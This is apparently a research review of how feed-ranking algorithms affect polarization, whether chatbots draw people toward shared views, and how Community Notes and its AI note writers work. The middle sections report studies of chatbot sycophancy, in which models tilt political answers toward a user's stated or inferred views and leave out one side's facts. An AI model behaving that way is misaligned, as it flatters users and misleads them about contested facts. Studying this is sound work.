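The analysis covers 9,386 people, of whom 2,729 kept their normal feeds as a control group. Taken together, the five rankings lowered affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party shrank by 1.5 points out of 100, partly because they felt cooler towards their own party. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points. Support for political violence, empathy with the other side and knowledge of the news did not measurably change.

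All five methods seemed to reduce polarization, but the effect was statistically significant for only two, "Add News" and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic". The results did not show which method was best. "Add News" did not leave people better informed, so more news in the feed seems to have softened people's feelings without correcting their beliefs.

Stray and colleagues compare the 1.5-point change with the growth of affective polarization in the United States, about 0.6 points a year over four decades. By that measure, the new rankings undid two and a half years of growth. The comparison makes the change sound bigger than it is, when it is so small that most people would not notice it in themselves. The change is also smaller than it looks beside the 2.1 points reported by Piccardi and colleagues, because their figure covers only warmth towards the other party, not the gap in warmth between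 the two parties.

However, the extension could not reach people's phones, where they do most of their scrolling. One-off exercises, such as a conversation or a quiz, lower polarization by an average of 5.4 points, but the effect tends to wear off. A platform, by contrast, could run a better ranking for every user indefinitely. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a whole platform changed its ranking, because politicians and journalists would then have a reason to write differently, but nobody has tested this.

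The commercial harm was small. People spent about 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests this might be because news about the other side is "kind of a downer", or because the team had no time to test the rankings on users first. Some team members are now building similar feeds for Bluesky.

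University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users* reports an experiment in which one experimental ranking led people to judge facts more accurately than either engagement-based or random ranking did. A bridging algorithm brought liberals and conservatives closer together in some cases. So a feed can be designed to inform people better, though the experiment doesn't establish that engagement-based ranking makes them worse informed than they would otherwise be.

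### Reasons to doubt that the harm is large

*Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, a 2024 review in *Nature* by Ceren Budak and colleagues, argues that most social media users see little false or inflammatory content, contrary to a common assumption, and that a small group with strong motives to look for it sees a great deal. Facebook's data fit the first part of this claim. In Nyhan and colleagues' control group, sources that Facebook had caught repeatedly posting misinformation supplied 0.76% of the posts people saw, or about two of the 267 posts in an average day. Political posts of any kind made up about 7% of what the typical user saw.

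If social media misled its users on a large scale, heavy users should be worse at telling true claims from false ones. In *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, Li, Bond and colleagues (2026) tested this in two groups of Americans, one surveyed around the 2020 election and the other during the COVID-19 pandemic. For each survey, they picked true and false stories that had recently spread widely on social media and asked participants to judge whether each was true. They also used software to record how long most participants spent on Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and Instagram.

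People averaged about 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect judgment, and their scores were not significantly related to recorded time on any of the four platforms. People who said they used YouTube a lot did slightly better, but the recorded data did not show this link. The study was not an experiment, and hours of use reveal little about what people saw, since an hour of cookery videos counts the same as an hour of vaccine rumours.

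An effect can also be serious for a few people but barely change the average. Suppose that 2% of users see most of the false content, and that it raises their affective polarization by half a standard deviation, which would be a large effect. The average across all users would rise by only 0.01 standard deviations, less than the roughly 0.019 that Nyhan and colleagues' sample could reliably detect. They also tested for larger effects in particular groups, such as people with strong views or very like-minded feeds, and found none in 272 tests. But their treatment reduced like-minded posts in general and did little to target the worst material seen by its heaviest consumers.

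Results from one country may not hold in another. Li and colleagues point to international research in which the link between social media use and false beliefs varies with the platform, the topic, people's trust in the news and the wider media environment. Almost all the experiments described above took place in the United States, usually during a presidential campaign, when many people have already made up their minds. The same platforms operate in countries where trust in news is falling and in countries where it is not, so they cannot fully explain either trend.

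The experiments are also short, and each changes the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else carries on as before. A person who leaves Facebook for six weeks still hears from friends who use it and still votes for politicians who write their speeches with Facebook in mind. Allcott and colleagues warn that closing Facebook for everyone could change how people get information and what news outlets cover. Their experiment could not measure either effect or undo any effects of earlier years of use.

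Critics of social media often use this point to explain away results near zero, but it also weakens their case, because it means the experiments have not found the large, slow harm that critics describe. The unmeasured effects might be good on balance, since people who leave Facebook tend to know less about the news. The small effects of a better ranking could also grow if a whole platform used it, or shrink as people who write provocative posts learn to get around it.

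### Did social media change people's views or reveal them?

In October 2025 the philosopher Dan Williams offered a different explanation for what people see online. He argued that social media mainly removed the gatekeepers. Editors used to keep many popular opinions out of print and broadcast media, and now anyone can publish them. In his view, hostility towards experts, conspiracy theories and resentment of immigrants were common long before social media, but educated people seldom came across them in the news.

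This explanation fits the networks' narrow range of opinion, the early fall in trust in the news, and Bor and Petersen's finding that most people who are hostile online are also hostile offline. It can also explain why trust would fall even if no false stories spread, because when ordinary people can publish, they publicize institutions' real mistakes as well as invented ones.

Both explanations predict an angrier public debate, so we can't use that anger to decide between them. Confidential surveys would be better evidence because they measure what people think in private. If social media mostly reveals existing views, people's survey answers should change little after they join, even as they start to say more in public. If algorithms do the damage, those answers should change, and more so with a ranked feed than with a chronological one. Neither feed has an editor, so the lack of one couldn't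 explain that difference.

The results of that comparison are mixed so far. Switching on X's ranking changed people's opinions on current issues, which revelation alone cannot explain. It did not change how they felt about the two parties, as Williams would expect. Brady and colleagues found that people learn from likes to express more outrage. This also counts against a pure revelation account, although it concerns what people post and not what they privately think.

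A more decisive experiment would randomly assign new users to a ranked or chronological feed and survey them for several years, starting before they first log in. Nyhan and colleagues call for longer experiments and for studies of new users. A platform could also change the ranking for whole cities at different times and compare them to detect society-wide effects. Even then, the two explanations might be hard to separate, because revealing a view may also strengthen it. Somebody who learns that thousands of strangers share a private suspicion may become surer of it.

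### How strong the evidence is for each harm

| Possible harm | Strength of evidence | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement-based ranking shows people more hostile posts | Strong | Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter and the Bluesky experiment; uncivil posts also fell by almost half in Facebook's chronological feed |
| Hostile posts make people angrier and sadder as they read | Moderate | Piccardi and colleagues; the effect did not last |
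| Hostile posts make people colder towards the other party | Moderate, for a small effect | Piccardi and colleagues, with some support from Stray and colleagues |
| A platform's ranking shifts political opinion in one direction | Moderate | Gauthier and colleagues; one platform, in 2023 |
| Ranking as a whole increases affective polarization | Weak | No detectable effect on X, Facebook or Instagram |
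| Social media makes the average user believe more false claims | Weak | Li and colleagues found no link; Allcott and colleagues found a possible small effect |
| Social media lowers trust in institutions | Weak | No detectable effect of hiding reshares; trust began to fall much earlier |
| False content seriously misleads the few who see most of it | Unknown | Averages can hide it, and few experiments target this group |
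| Social media harms society as a whole over many years | Unknown | No experiment has been long or broad enough |

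## The argument that chatbots draw people toward a shared view

In early 2026, four writers argued that chatbots will bring people's views of the world closer together. They present this as a remedy for the damage done by social media, though the experiments on feeds suggest they overestimate that damage. Their argument would matter even if feeds were harmless, because people who disagree about basic facts could still move closer together by asking the same chatbot.

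Matthews, who made the case first, calls a medium "diverging" if its spread drives people's pictures of reality apart and "converging" if it draws them together. The printing press was diverging, partly because readers could compare texts side by side and spot contradictions. Network television was converging, and Matthews expects chatbots to be too. His main example is the death of Renee Good, whom a US immigration agent shot in Minneapolis in January 2026. Users on X asked Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company, whether Good had been trying to run the agent over, and it answered that she had not. Many conservatives in the thread disliked the answer. Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers, with a few more caveats.

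Dan Williams, the philosopher who argues that social media mainly removed the gatekeepers, developed the argument that chatbots draw people toward a shared view in *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, published on 3 March. Chris Roper's *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (2026) quotes its central claim, that LLMs are "a technocratising force" that returns influence to experts. The economics blogger Noah Smith made a related case in *Save us, Digital Cronkite*, which Asia Times republished. On 28 March John Burn-Murdoch, a data journalist at the *Financial Times*, published a test of the argument.

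### The five premises

Put together from the four essays, the argument runs as follows:

1. Chatbots learn from similar data. Matthews says that the leading models go through the same kind of training on very similar collections of text, so they are unlikely to disagree deeply about what a video shows.
2. They give most users much the same answer. Matthews thinks few people supply enough context to make much difference.
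3. The answers lean toward expert or moderate opinion.
4. People ask and listen. Matthews cites an internal OpenAI study in which about half of ChatGPT use consisted of asking for something to be explained or looked up, rather than getting a task done. Williams adds that chatbots never tire of follow-up questions and explain things politely, without the condescension that people often hear from human experts.
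5. Companies profit from accuracy. Williams argues that a business selling "expert-level intelligence in everyone's hands" has little use for a partisan or unreliable product, and that false answers expose it to lawsuits and bad publicity.

Matthews calls the idea a "provisional theory" and says the main reason to doubt it is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. According to the news site Hvylya, Williams calls the thesis "highly speculative" and says it rests mostly on his own extensive use of chatbots.

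Smith's own history weakens the comparison with television. In the 1930s the radio host Charles Coughlin, who praised Hitler, built a large audience with the newest broadcasting technology. Smith argues that news was calmer in later decades because local newspaper monopolies and scarce broadcast frequencies kept such people out. No similar barrier keeps out one-sided chatbots. A company that sees a market for one can build it, so chatbots will stay similar only as long as developers find that worthwhile.

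### Average opinion or expert opinion

Smith and Williams agree that chatbots will moderate public debate, but they disagree about why. Smith attributes this to the training data. A Democrat who discusses politics with friends mostly hears other Democrats, whereas a chatbot has learned from text by supporters of both parties and so offers "something closer to the average of the country". Williams thinks chatbots' answers follow expert opinion, which may be far from the average.

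On many questions the two theories predict the same answer, but genetically modified food is an exception. Major scientific bodies have concluded that the approved crops are as safe to eat as conventional ones, though much of the public has doubts. A chatbot that reflected average opinion would describe the question as unsettled and perhaps advise caution, while one that reflected expert opinion would answer that the approved crops are safe. The difference matters most for people in the middle. Smith's theory implies that a chatbot would leave their views roughly where they are and draw people at both extremes toward them. If Williams is right, it could shift the whole population, including the moderate majority that Smith wants to see represented.

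The evidence on political questions fits Smith's theory poorly. Burn-Murdoch found that most chatbots nudged most people slightly to the left, while Grok nudged most people to the right. A chatbot at the national average would push about as many people one way as the other. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) summarizes earlier work by Shibani Santurkar and colleagues, which found that leading models tracked the opinions of educated, liberal Americans more closely than those of the general public. That finding is closer to Williams's prediction, although educated liberals are not experts on most subjects. On questions of value, such as how much to weigh liberty against equality, it is unclear who the experts would be.

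Smith's reasoning about the data is also flawed. Web text comes disproportionately from people who write a lot, and the people who post most about politics are the most partisan. If models simply averaged that text, they would give extra weight to the people Smith calls the "Shouting Class". Post-training, the later stages of training, probably tones the answers down. Smith mentions it only in a footnote, which says that reinforcement learning (training by reward) matters more for mathematics and coding than for politics.

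### Burn-Murdoch's simulated conversations

Burn-Murdoch started from tens of thousands of survey answers about policy and society, which Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) traces to the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans. James Rosen-Birch, an organizational scientist, described the method in a critique for UnHerd (2026). Burn-Murdoch used LLMs to simulate users and instructed half of them on what to believe, based on the survey. The simulated users then discussed political subjects with the main chatbots. Burn-Murdoch estimated each user's final position by averaging the user's opening position, weighted at 80%, and the chatbot's response, weighted at 20%.

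According to the article quoted in beSpacific's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, every chatbot moved people away from the most extreme positions. Grok nudged them towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek nudged them towards the centre-left by a similar amount. On average, hardliners on both sides became more moderate even when the chatbots had information about their politics.

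The averaging can be worked through by hand. Suppose that two users stand at 90 and 10 on a scale from 0 to 100.

| What the chatbot answers | First user ends at | Second user ends at | Gap (80 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 to both | 83 | 19 | 64 |
| 80 to the first, 20 to the second | 88 | 12 | 76 |
| 90 to the first, 10 to the second | 90 | 10 | 80 |

In general:

new gap = 0.8 × gap between the users + 0.2 × gap between the answers

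The users converge whenever the answers are closer together than the users are, and they converge more when the answers are more alike. The formula therefore guarantees some convergence unless a chatbot exaggerates its users' differences. The test can show where the answers lie but not how far people move, because the 20% is an assumption. If that figure were literally true, ten conversations in which both users heard 55 would shrink the gap between them from 80 to less than 9, which is implausible.

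Rosen-Birch challenges the 20% figure. Burn-Murdoch justified it with a study in *Science* of people talking to LLMs, but the researchers had told the models to persuade, so the results don't show how far an ordinary chatbot shifts someone who has only asked a question. Rosen-Birch also doubts that an LLM playing a voter reacts as a voter would, since LLMs tend to be agreeable and to seek consensus.

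These objections cast doubt on the size of the claimed effect but mostly don't affect the comparison between chatbots, which depends on what the chatbots answered. Rosen-Birch goes too far in writing that Burn-Murdoch completely ignored sycophancy, since the article reports a check for it. That check may not have been realistic, though, because a real user could reveal far more over months of conversation than a simulated user does in a single exchange.

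The averaging also assumes that a user at 90 who hears 80 will move to 88, but the same user might take the answer as confirmation and become surer. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which interactions with AI made some people's attitudes more extreme or raised their confidence in biased views. If that is common, partisans could hear fairly moderate answers and still move further apart.

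### Agreement between chatbots

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Jiang and colleagues, is the study most often cited to show that chatbots are similar. It compared models' responses to requests with no single correct answer, and reported that one model tends to repeat itself and that different models produce strikingly similar text. Smith takes this as evidence that chatbots will make opinion more uniform.

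Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined the original study's main results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found them weaker than they looked. In the best-known example, the models' answers to the request "Write a metaphor involving time" supposedly fell into just two clusters. Schaeffer and colleagues checked this in several ways, including labelling what each response compared time to, and every check contradicted it. They also criticized the study's baseline, which compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests. Two answers about time will resemble each other more than an answer about time resembles one about cooking, whoever wrote them. Some similarity remained beyond this effect. They leave open whether the hivemind is real, but found that changing the prompt reliably makes responses more varied.

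Neither result bears closely on shared facts, because chatbots could agree or disagree about who won an election regardless of how similar their metaphors or writing styles are. Smith cites a more direct comparison, a study of fact-checking on X in which the chatbots Grok and Perplexity gave matching verdicts on 52.6% of the posts that both rated and opposite verdicts on 13.6%. So the close agreement in Matthews's example, where everyone could watch the same video, is probably not typical of the claims that people argue about online.

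### How answers change with the user's politics

Törnberg and Schimmel tested whether chatbots give everyone the same answers to political questions. They put multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys and two standard political quizzes to six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They compared each model's answers with those of real Democrats and Republicans.

All six models leaned left on all three instruments when they had no information about the person asking. The lean was modest on the full set of 1,540 Pew questions, with 57 to 63% of answers closer to Democrats'. On the 500 questions that divide the parties most, the share was 70 to 77%. The researchers then asked those 500 questions again with a short opening, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

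| Who was asking | Answers closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' |
|---|---|
| No information | 70–77% |
| A university researcher auditing AI | Within 5 points of the same model's share with no information |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

A single sentence moved every model's answers to the Republican side. The shift was about eight times as large for the conservative as for the progressive, partly because the answers were already close to the Democrats' and had little room to move further left.

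Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that part of the default lean may itself be an attempt to please the user. They asked models which answer the user wanted to hear. When the models had no information about the user, 75% of their picks were the answer Democrats prefer, and this rose to 87% when the user was described as a progressive Democrat. In a separate test, the models mostly guessed that the user was a researcher, pollster or academic. The researchers acknowledge that a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what causes it. But anyone measuring a chatbot's "true" politics has to choose what to tell it about the user, and the result depends on that choice.

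These numbers also give a rough idea of how much convergence remains. By definition, Democrats' own answers are closer to the Democratic position on every question and Republicans' own answers are closer to it on none, a difference of 100 percentage points. The models' answers to the two groups differed by somewhere between 42 and 79 points. The answers therefore shifted much of the way toward the users' positions but not all of it, which fits Burn-Murdoch's finding that some moderation remains when a chatbot has information about a user's politics. If the answers in his formula were 60% as far apart as the users, the gap would fall from 80 to about 74 instead of 64. The comparison is crude because it counts which party an answer was nearer to, not how near it was.

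A user's wording can shift a chatbot's answer towards one political side, even if the user never names a party. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. One test changed only the vocabulary, for example by asking about "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants". Answers moved towards the side that favours the term used, by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale. They crossed to the other side of the issue in 16.9% of paired questions for open-weight models, which anyone can download, and in 4.2% for closed models, which only their developers control. The lower figure is more relevant to most people, since popular chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on closed models. When the researchers supplied a profile of the user, stated ideology changed the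 answers far more than race, gender, age or education did.

Fu and colleagues tested separately how chatbots respond to users' stated opinions and to the groups users belong to. They showed 13 models short news items containing evidence for both sides of a policy dispute and asked for an opinion. Some prompts added a description of the user, such as a religious conservative, and others added a first-person argument for one side. Three LLMs, two of which were among the 13 tested, scored each answer from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). The results varied greatly between models. Kimi K2.5's answers shifted by up to 9 points to match a right-leaning description, but they shifted away from opinions that users stated. Llama 3.3's answers changed much less with the description but followed stated opinions closely. A company could therefore train a model to resist users' arguments and still have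 one that stereotypes them.

Fu and colleagues' most troubling result for the hope of shared facts is that models more often left out one side's facts or arguments, while giving the other's, when they had information about the user. This happened in 9% of answers when the model had only the news item, 20% when it had a description of the user, and 28% when the user had stated an opinion. The scoring, done by LLM judges, is imperfect. In a check on 100 answers, their scores for political stance agreed only moderately with people's (a correlation of 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement). Asking for an opinion is also more likely to produce a one-sided answer than asking a plain question.

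All three studies deal mainly with policy positions, so they are stronger evidence against the claim that chatbots moderate opinion than against Matthews's claim about basic facts. A chatbot could flatter a conservative's view of immigration and still give everyone the same figure for border crossings. Most of the tests also supplied the user's politics in one prompt, whereas in ordinary use that information builds up gradually. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) points out that a chatbot can infer people's views from their choice of words and carry the inference over into later sessions, possibly without their noticing. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) made the test more realistic by giving models participants' own chat histories and asking the participants how closely explanations of ten political topics matched their views. It found that context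 often made models more sycophantic, though this overall finding also covers forms of sycophancy unrelated to politics. As companies add memory to their products, fewer people will ask questions "without much context", the condition under which Matthews expects chatbots to converge.

### Whether people ask and listen

Chatbots can draw people toward a shared view only if those people ask them about public affairs, and few Americans rely much on AI tools for news so far. Many of the others still ask chatbots about claims that puzzle them, and X users ask Grok "is this true?" thousands of times a day, according to The Argument's *Are you there Grok?*. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), written by political scientists, predicts that AI will reinforce people's existing habits more than change them, that most people will still consume little political news, and that durable shifts in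 public opinion will remain hard to produce.

The best evidence would come from following real users over time. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) comes closer to this with an experiment in two waves, the first in September 2025. American Democrats and Republicans each chose an issue that mattered to them, described their position and discussed politics with a chatbot. They rated their warmth towards both parties before and after the conversation, and afterwards also estimated how many people in each party would agree with them. Conversations that challenged people's expectations about the parties reduced polarization. But the researchers designed the conversations for a purpose, which is not the case when someone asks ChatGPT about tariffs in everyday use.

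Researchers could test the hope more directly by randomly assigning thousands of people to use either an ordinary chatbot with its memory on or no chatbot for several months. They would then measure whether Democrats' and Republicans' factual beliefs had moved closer together, and whether those beliefs had become more accurate.

The profit motive is a weaker safeguard for politics than for other subjects. A customer who gets broken code or a wrong train time finds out quickly and may cancel a subscription. Few people discover that an answer about crime or immigration was slanted, and those who agree with the slant may like the product better. William Brady, one of the researchers behind the Bluesky experiment, and Eli Finkel call the optimists' case "seductive". In *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, they say they would like it to be true but expect the opposite.

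### Lippmann's intelligence bureaus

Even if every premise holds and people do converge on what experts think, their agreement would not make their beliefs true, as Smith concedes in a footnote. He also notes that many people felt stifled by conformity in the 1950s, now often recalled as an age of consensus.

The idea of having experts interpret the facts for the public is much older than chatbots. About a century ago the American journalist Walter Lippmann argued that the modern world had become too large for anyone to understand firsthand. As Hvylya recounts, he proposed "intelligence bureaus" that would gather facts by scientific methods and explain them to officials and citizens. After the Second World War, Western countries built something like this through larger civil services, science agencies and a more professional press. Williams calls the period a golden age of technocracy and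 says that chatbots now do the bureaus' work, although the companies that built them sought profit and did not plan this.

Lippmann's critics did not share his trust in experts to serve the public, and critics of the new argument distrust it for much the same reason. From Arse to Elbow's *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a blog post about Burn-Murdoch's article, suggests that journalists and commentators have their own interest in the story because social media weakened their position. Roper objects that the public would be exchanging media owners for AI companies that have even less interest in holding the powerful to account.

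Williams accepts much of this. He writes that expert opinion is "often biased and wrong" and that chatbots might reduce the diversity of ideas in society. He replies that people can deal with these problems only if they recognize chatbots as a corrective to social media rather than more of the same. He also thinks chatbots improve on human experts because anyone can question them at length and ask for the evidence behind a claim.

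That advantage helps a person who has misunderstood the experts, but it helps much less when the experts are mistaken, because the chatbot learned from what they wrote and will tend to defend their error just as patiently and courteously. Asking other chatbots may not help either. If they learned from similar text, as Matthews supposes, they are likely to share the mistake, and a user may take their agreement for independent confirmation.

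## Notes that need agreement across political sides, and AI that writes them

Community Notes, a feature of X, relies on corrections that people on different sides already accept, whereas chatbots might bring people closer together by giving them similar answers. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts. X displays a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, which is a form of bridging. Since September 2025, X has also let AI systems write notes, though only people can rate them.

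### From a draft to a displayed note

Twitter started the system in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2025), in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, describe how it works:

1. Joining. A volunteer needs an account that has been active for six months, a verified phone number and a clean record. Newcomers can only rate other people's notes. They earn the right to write by giving ratings that match the notes' eventual status.
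2. Writing. The volunteer explains what is wrong with a post or missing from it, usually with a link to a source. Any user can request a note.
3. Rating. Other volunteers call the note helpful (which counts as 1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0).
4. Scoring. Software turns the ratings into a helpfulness score, and X displays the note under the post if the score is high enough. Later ratings can lower the score again, and the note then disappears.

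In the first year, a note needed "helpful" ratings from 84% of its raters, regardless of their politics. A determined group on one side could reach that threshold alone, and volunteers tended to approve notes by people who shared their politics. Twitter switched to bridging in March 2022. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, report that raters became less polarized after the change.

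### How the score rewards agreement

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the model behind the score. It predicts how each person will rate each note:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The software finds the set of numbers that best reproduces all the ratings people have given, without any information about who is on the left or the right. Raters who often agree get similar viewpoint numbers, and those who often disagree get opposite ones. In practice these numbers follow politics closely, with negative numbers on the left and positive ones on the right. When a rater and a note have the same sign, their product is positive and the model predicts a good rating. This product, the last term, therefore accounts for partisan approval, and the note's helpfulness is the approval that remains.

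In an invented example, two notes each receive ten ratings. The overall mean is 0.3, every rater has a leniency of zero, and left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1 while right-leaning raters have +1.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters | 8, all "helpful" | 5, of whom 4 "helpful" |
| Right-leaning raters | 2, both "not helpful" | 5, of whom 4 "helpful" |
| Average rating | 0.8 | 0.8 |
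| Note's viewpoint | −0.5 | 0 |
| Note's helpfulness | 0.2 | 0.5 |

For note A, the model predicts 1 for the left (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5) and 0 for the right (0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5). For note B, both sides average 0.8, so the viewpoint term is zero and everything above the mean counts as helpfulness. In the 2022 version, a note appeared if its helpfulness score was at least 0.40 and was marked as not helpful if the score was −0.08 or less. Note B would therefore appear, while note A would be held for more ratings.

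In this simple case, a note's helpfulness equals the midpoint between the two sides' average ratings, minus the overall mean. Adding another hundred left-leaning raters who liked note A would leave its score at 0.2. But a note can score well without pleasing both sides equally. One that pleased all the left-leaning raters and 60% of the right-leaning ones would score 0.5, the same as note B.

If the right didn't rate note A at all, the ratings alone could not show whether the note was helpful or merely partisan. The software resolves this by penalizing large numbers, and Wojcik and colleagues made the penalty five times as heavy for helpfulness as for viewpoint. When the praise is unanimous but comes from only one side, the explanation with the smallest penalty attributes only a sixth of the surplus to helpfulness, which in this example is about 0.12, far below the threshold.

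The software also runs the calculation twice. After the first run, it drops volunteers whose early ratings matched the provisional results less than two-thirds of the time, and those who had written poorly rated notes. In the first data set, these filters removed about half of raters. They keep out careless and hostile raters, but they could also remove someone who is often right when most others are wrong. X has revised the system several times since but still uses a model of this kind.

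### What displayed notes do

Wojcik and colleagues tested whether notes change beliefs by showing misleading tweets to thousands of Twitter users and adding notes for a random subset. In April 2022, people who saw a note chosen by the algorithm were about 26% less likely to agree with the tweet's main claim. The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans. In an earlier round, agreement fell by 41% with notes chosen by bridging, compared with 22% with notes chosen by the old 84% rule. The researchers worked for Twitter. The surveys measured beliefs immediately, so they don't show how long the change lasts.

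However, notes made no significant difference when the survey asked whether the tweet was "accurate". Wojcik and colleagues suspect that many people accept that the specific claim is false but still feel that the tweet expresses a larger truth.

Notes also reduce sharing. In a randomized test on Twitter, people who could see a post's note were 25 to 34% less likely to like or retweet the post. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites two later studies of posts that had gained a note. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues found a 46% drop in reposts. Yuwei Chuai and colleagues found that notes cut the spread of misleading posts by an average of 62% and roughly doubled the odds that the posters would delete them.

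These figures describe what happens after a note appears, and notes usually appear late. Thomas Renault and colleagues, whose work Mohammadi and colleagues review, found that the average note took 15 hours to appear, by which time a post had typically reached 80% of its audience. Halving the reposts from then on would prevent only about a tenth of the total spread. In Mohammadi and colleagues' own data, which cover the system's first four years, the average delay was 26 hours.

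X displayed 8.3% of the 1.6 million notes that volunteers wrote in those four years, while 87.7% still needed more ratings or more agreement. Only 13.55% of the posts with a proposed note ever carried one. Donald Trump's August 2023 post of his police mugshot drew 90 notes, more than any other post, but none qualified for display.

The evidence is less encouraging for the hope of calmer politics. Another study in the same review found that replies to a post contained 13.2% more anger and 16% more moral outrage after a note appeared, with larger increases on political posts. The anger may be aimed at the person who posted the falsehood, but a correction can evidently improve people's beliefs while worsening the tone of the conversation.

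X began testing a new way of scoring notes in November 2025 after criticism that they came too slowly, according to a public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. Mehrotra (2026) reports in *X could soon alert you when a post you liked or reposted* that X is also working on alerts for people who liked, reposted or replied to a post before it received a note. These alerts could reach some of the people whom a late note misses.

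### Versions on other platforms

Meta, TikTok and YouTube have introduced similar systems, which are newer and more experimental. Meta made the largest change by replacing its professional fact-checking programme in the United States with notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. University of Notre Dame's *Facebook Community Notes* reproduces Meta's rules, under which a note appears only when contributors who normally disagree with each other find it helpful. As on X, the software uses contributors' past ratings to judge whether they normally disagree.

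The midterm elections of November 2026 were the first nationwide US vote since that change. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks*, found that volunteers did correct politicians, but that some of their notes weren't fact checks and that they behaved differently from professional fact-checkers. Volunteers also draw on professionals' work. Mohammadi and colleagues cite research in which one in twenty notes on X referred to a fact-checking organization, with a higher share on sensitive topics. A platform that stops paying fact-checkers may therefore weaken one of its volunteers' sources.

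### Opening the system to AI

Unpaid volunteers spend time researching and writing notes, so X lets outsiders connect AI writers to Community Notes, under rules that Miller and colleagues describe. An AI writer must first pass checks on its 50 latest drafts. At least 95% must have working links, at least 98% must be free of abuse, and a model trained on past ratings must score enough of them as addressing the post's claim without adding opinion. The writer's daily quota then depends on its hit rate, which is the number of its notes rated helpful minus the number rated not helpful, divided by its total number of notes. A 10% hit rate allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. Raters see a label on AI notes.

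Miller and colleagues work for SpaceXAI, the Musk company that runs Community Notes, and they built the busiest AI writer, Community Writer. It uses two versions of Grok, one of which they trained on notes that people had found helpful. Other models then filter out drafts that seem unlikely to pass. Once a note is up for rating, the software checks its ratings every minute and may delete the note after as few as three ratings if they look bad. This saves volunteers' time, because a note usually needs about ten ratings before it can appear.

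In June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed ones, while using only 22% of all ratings. Since AI writers arrived, the number of notes displayed each day has risen by 86%. Indicator, a publication about online deception, found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) adds that X runs the six dominant AI accounts. Volunteers can still refuse any of these notes, but half of the notes that readers see therefore come from the platform's owner, in a system that X promoted as a way to bring in more voices.

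### A field test of AI notes

AI notes seem to do well overall. *New R Street Study*, from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, examined 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026 and found that AI accounts outperformed people. But AI writers and people often work on different posts, and some posts are much easier to correct than others. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) addressed this by comparing AI and human notes on the same posts.

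The researchers built their own AI writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. For each post users had flagged, Grok searched the web and X for evidence. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, then assessed whether the post needed a note. It rejected 29% of posts as unlikely to mislead anyone and another 7% for lack of evidence. It wrote notes for the rest, and the software checked each note's length, links and tone before submitting it. The system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts, and 42,521 volunteers rated the two sets a total of 108,169 times.

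| Measure | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Average helpfulness score on X | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Displayed by X | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Marked "not helpful" by X | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| "Helpful" ratings from left-leaning raters | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| "Helpful" ratings from centrist raters | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| "Helpful" ratings from right-leaning raters | 73.1% | 67.5% |
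| Average score, counting only people who rated every note on a post | 0.21 | 0.18 |

Raters of every political leaning preferred the AI notes, yet X's own scores for AI and human notes did not differ significantly. Timing caused this discrepancy, because X gave AI writers a post only after enough users had flagged it, while people could start at once. On posts with both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came first, and earlier notes collect more ratings.

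Having few ratings lowers a note's score even when all of them are good. The scoring model applies a penalty that pulls every note's helpfulness score towards zero, and the penalty's effect shrinks as ratings accumulate. Suppose the penalty has the weight of ten ratings and two notes would each score 0.50 without it. If one has 51 ratings, it would score 0.50 × 51/61 = 0.42 and appear. If the other has 22, it would score 0.50 × 22/32 = 0.34 and stay hidden.

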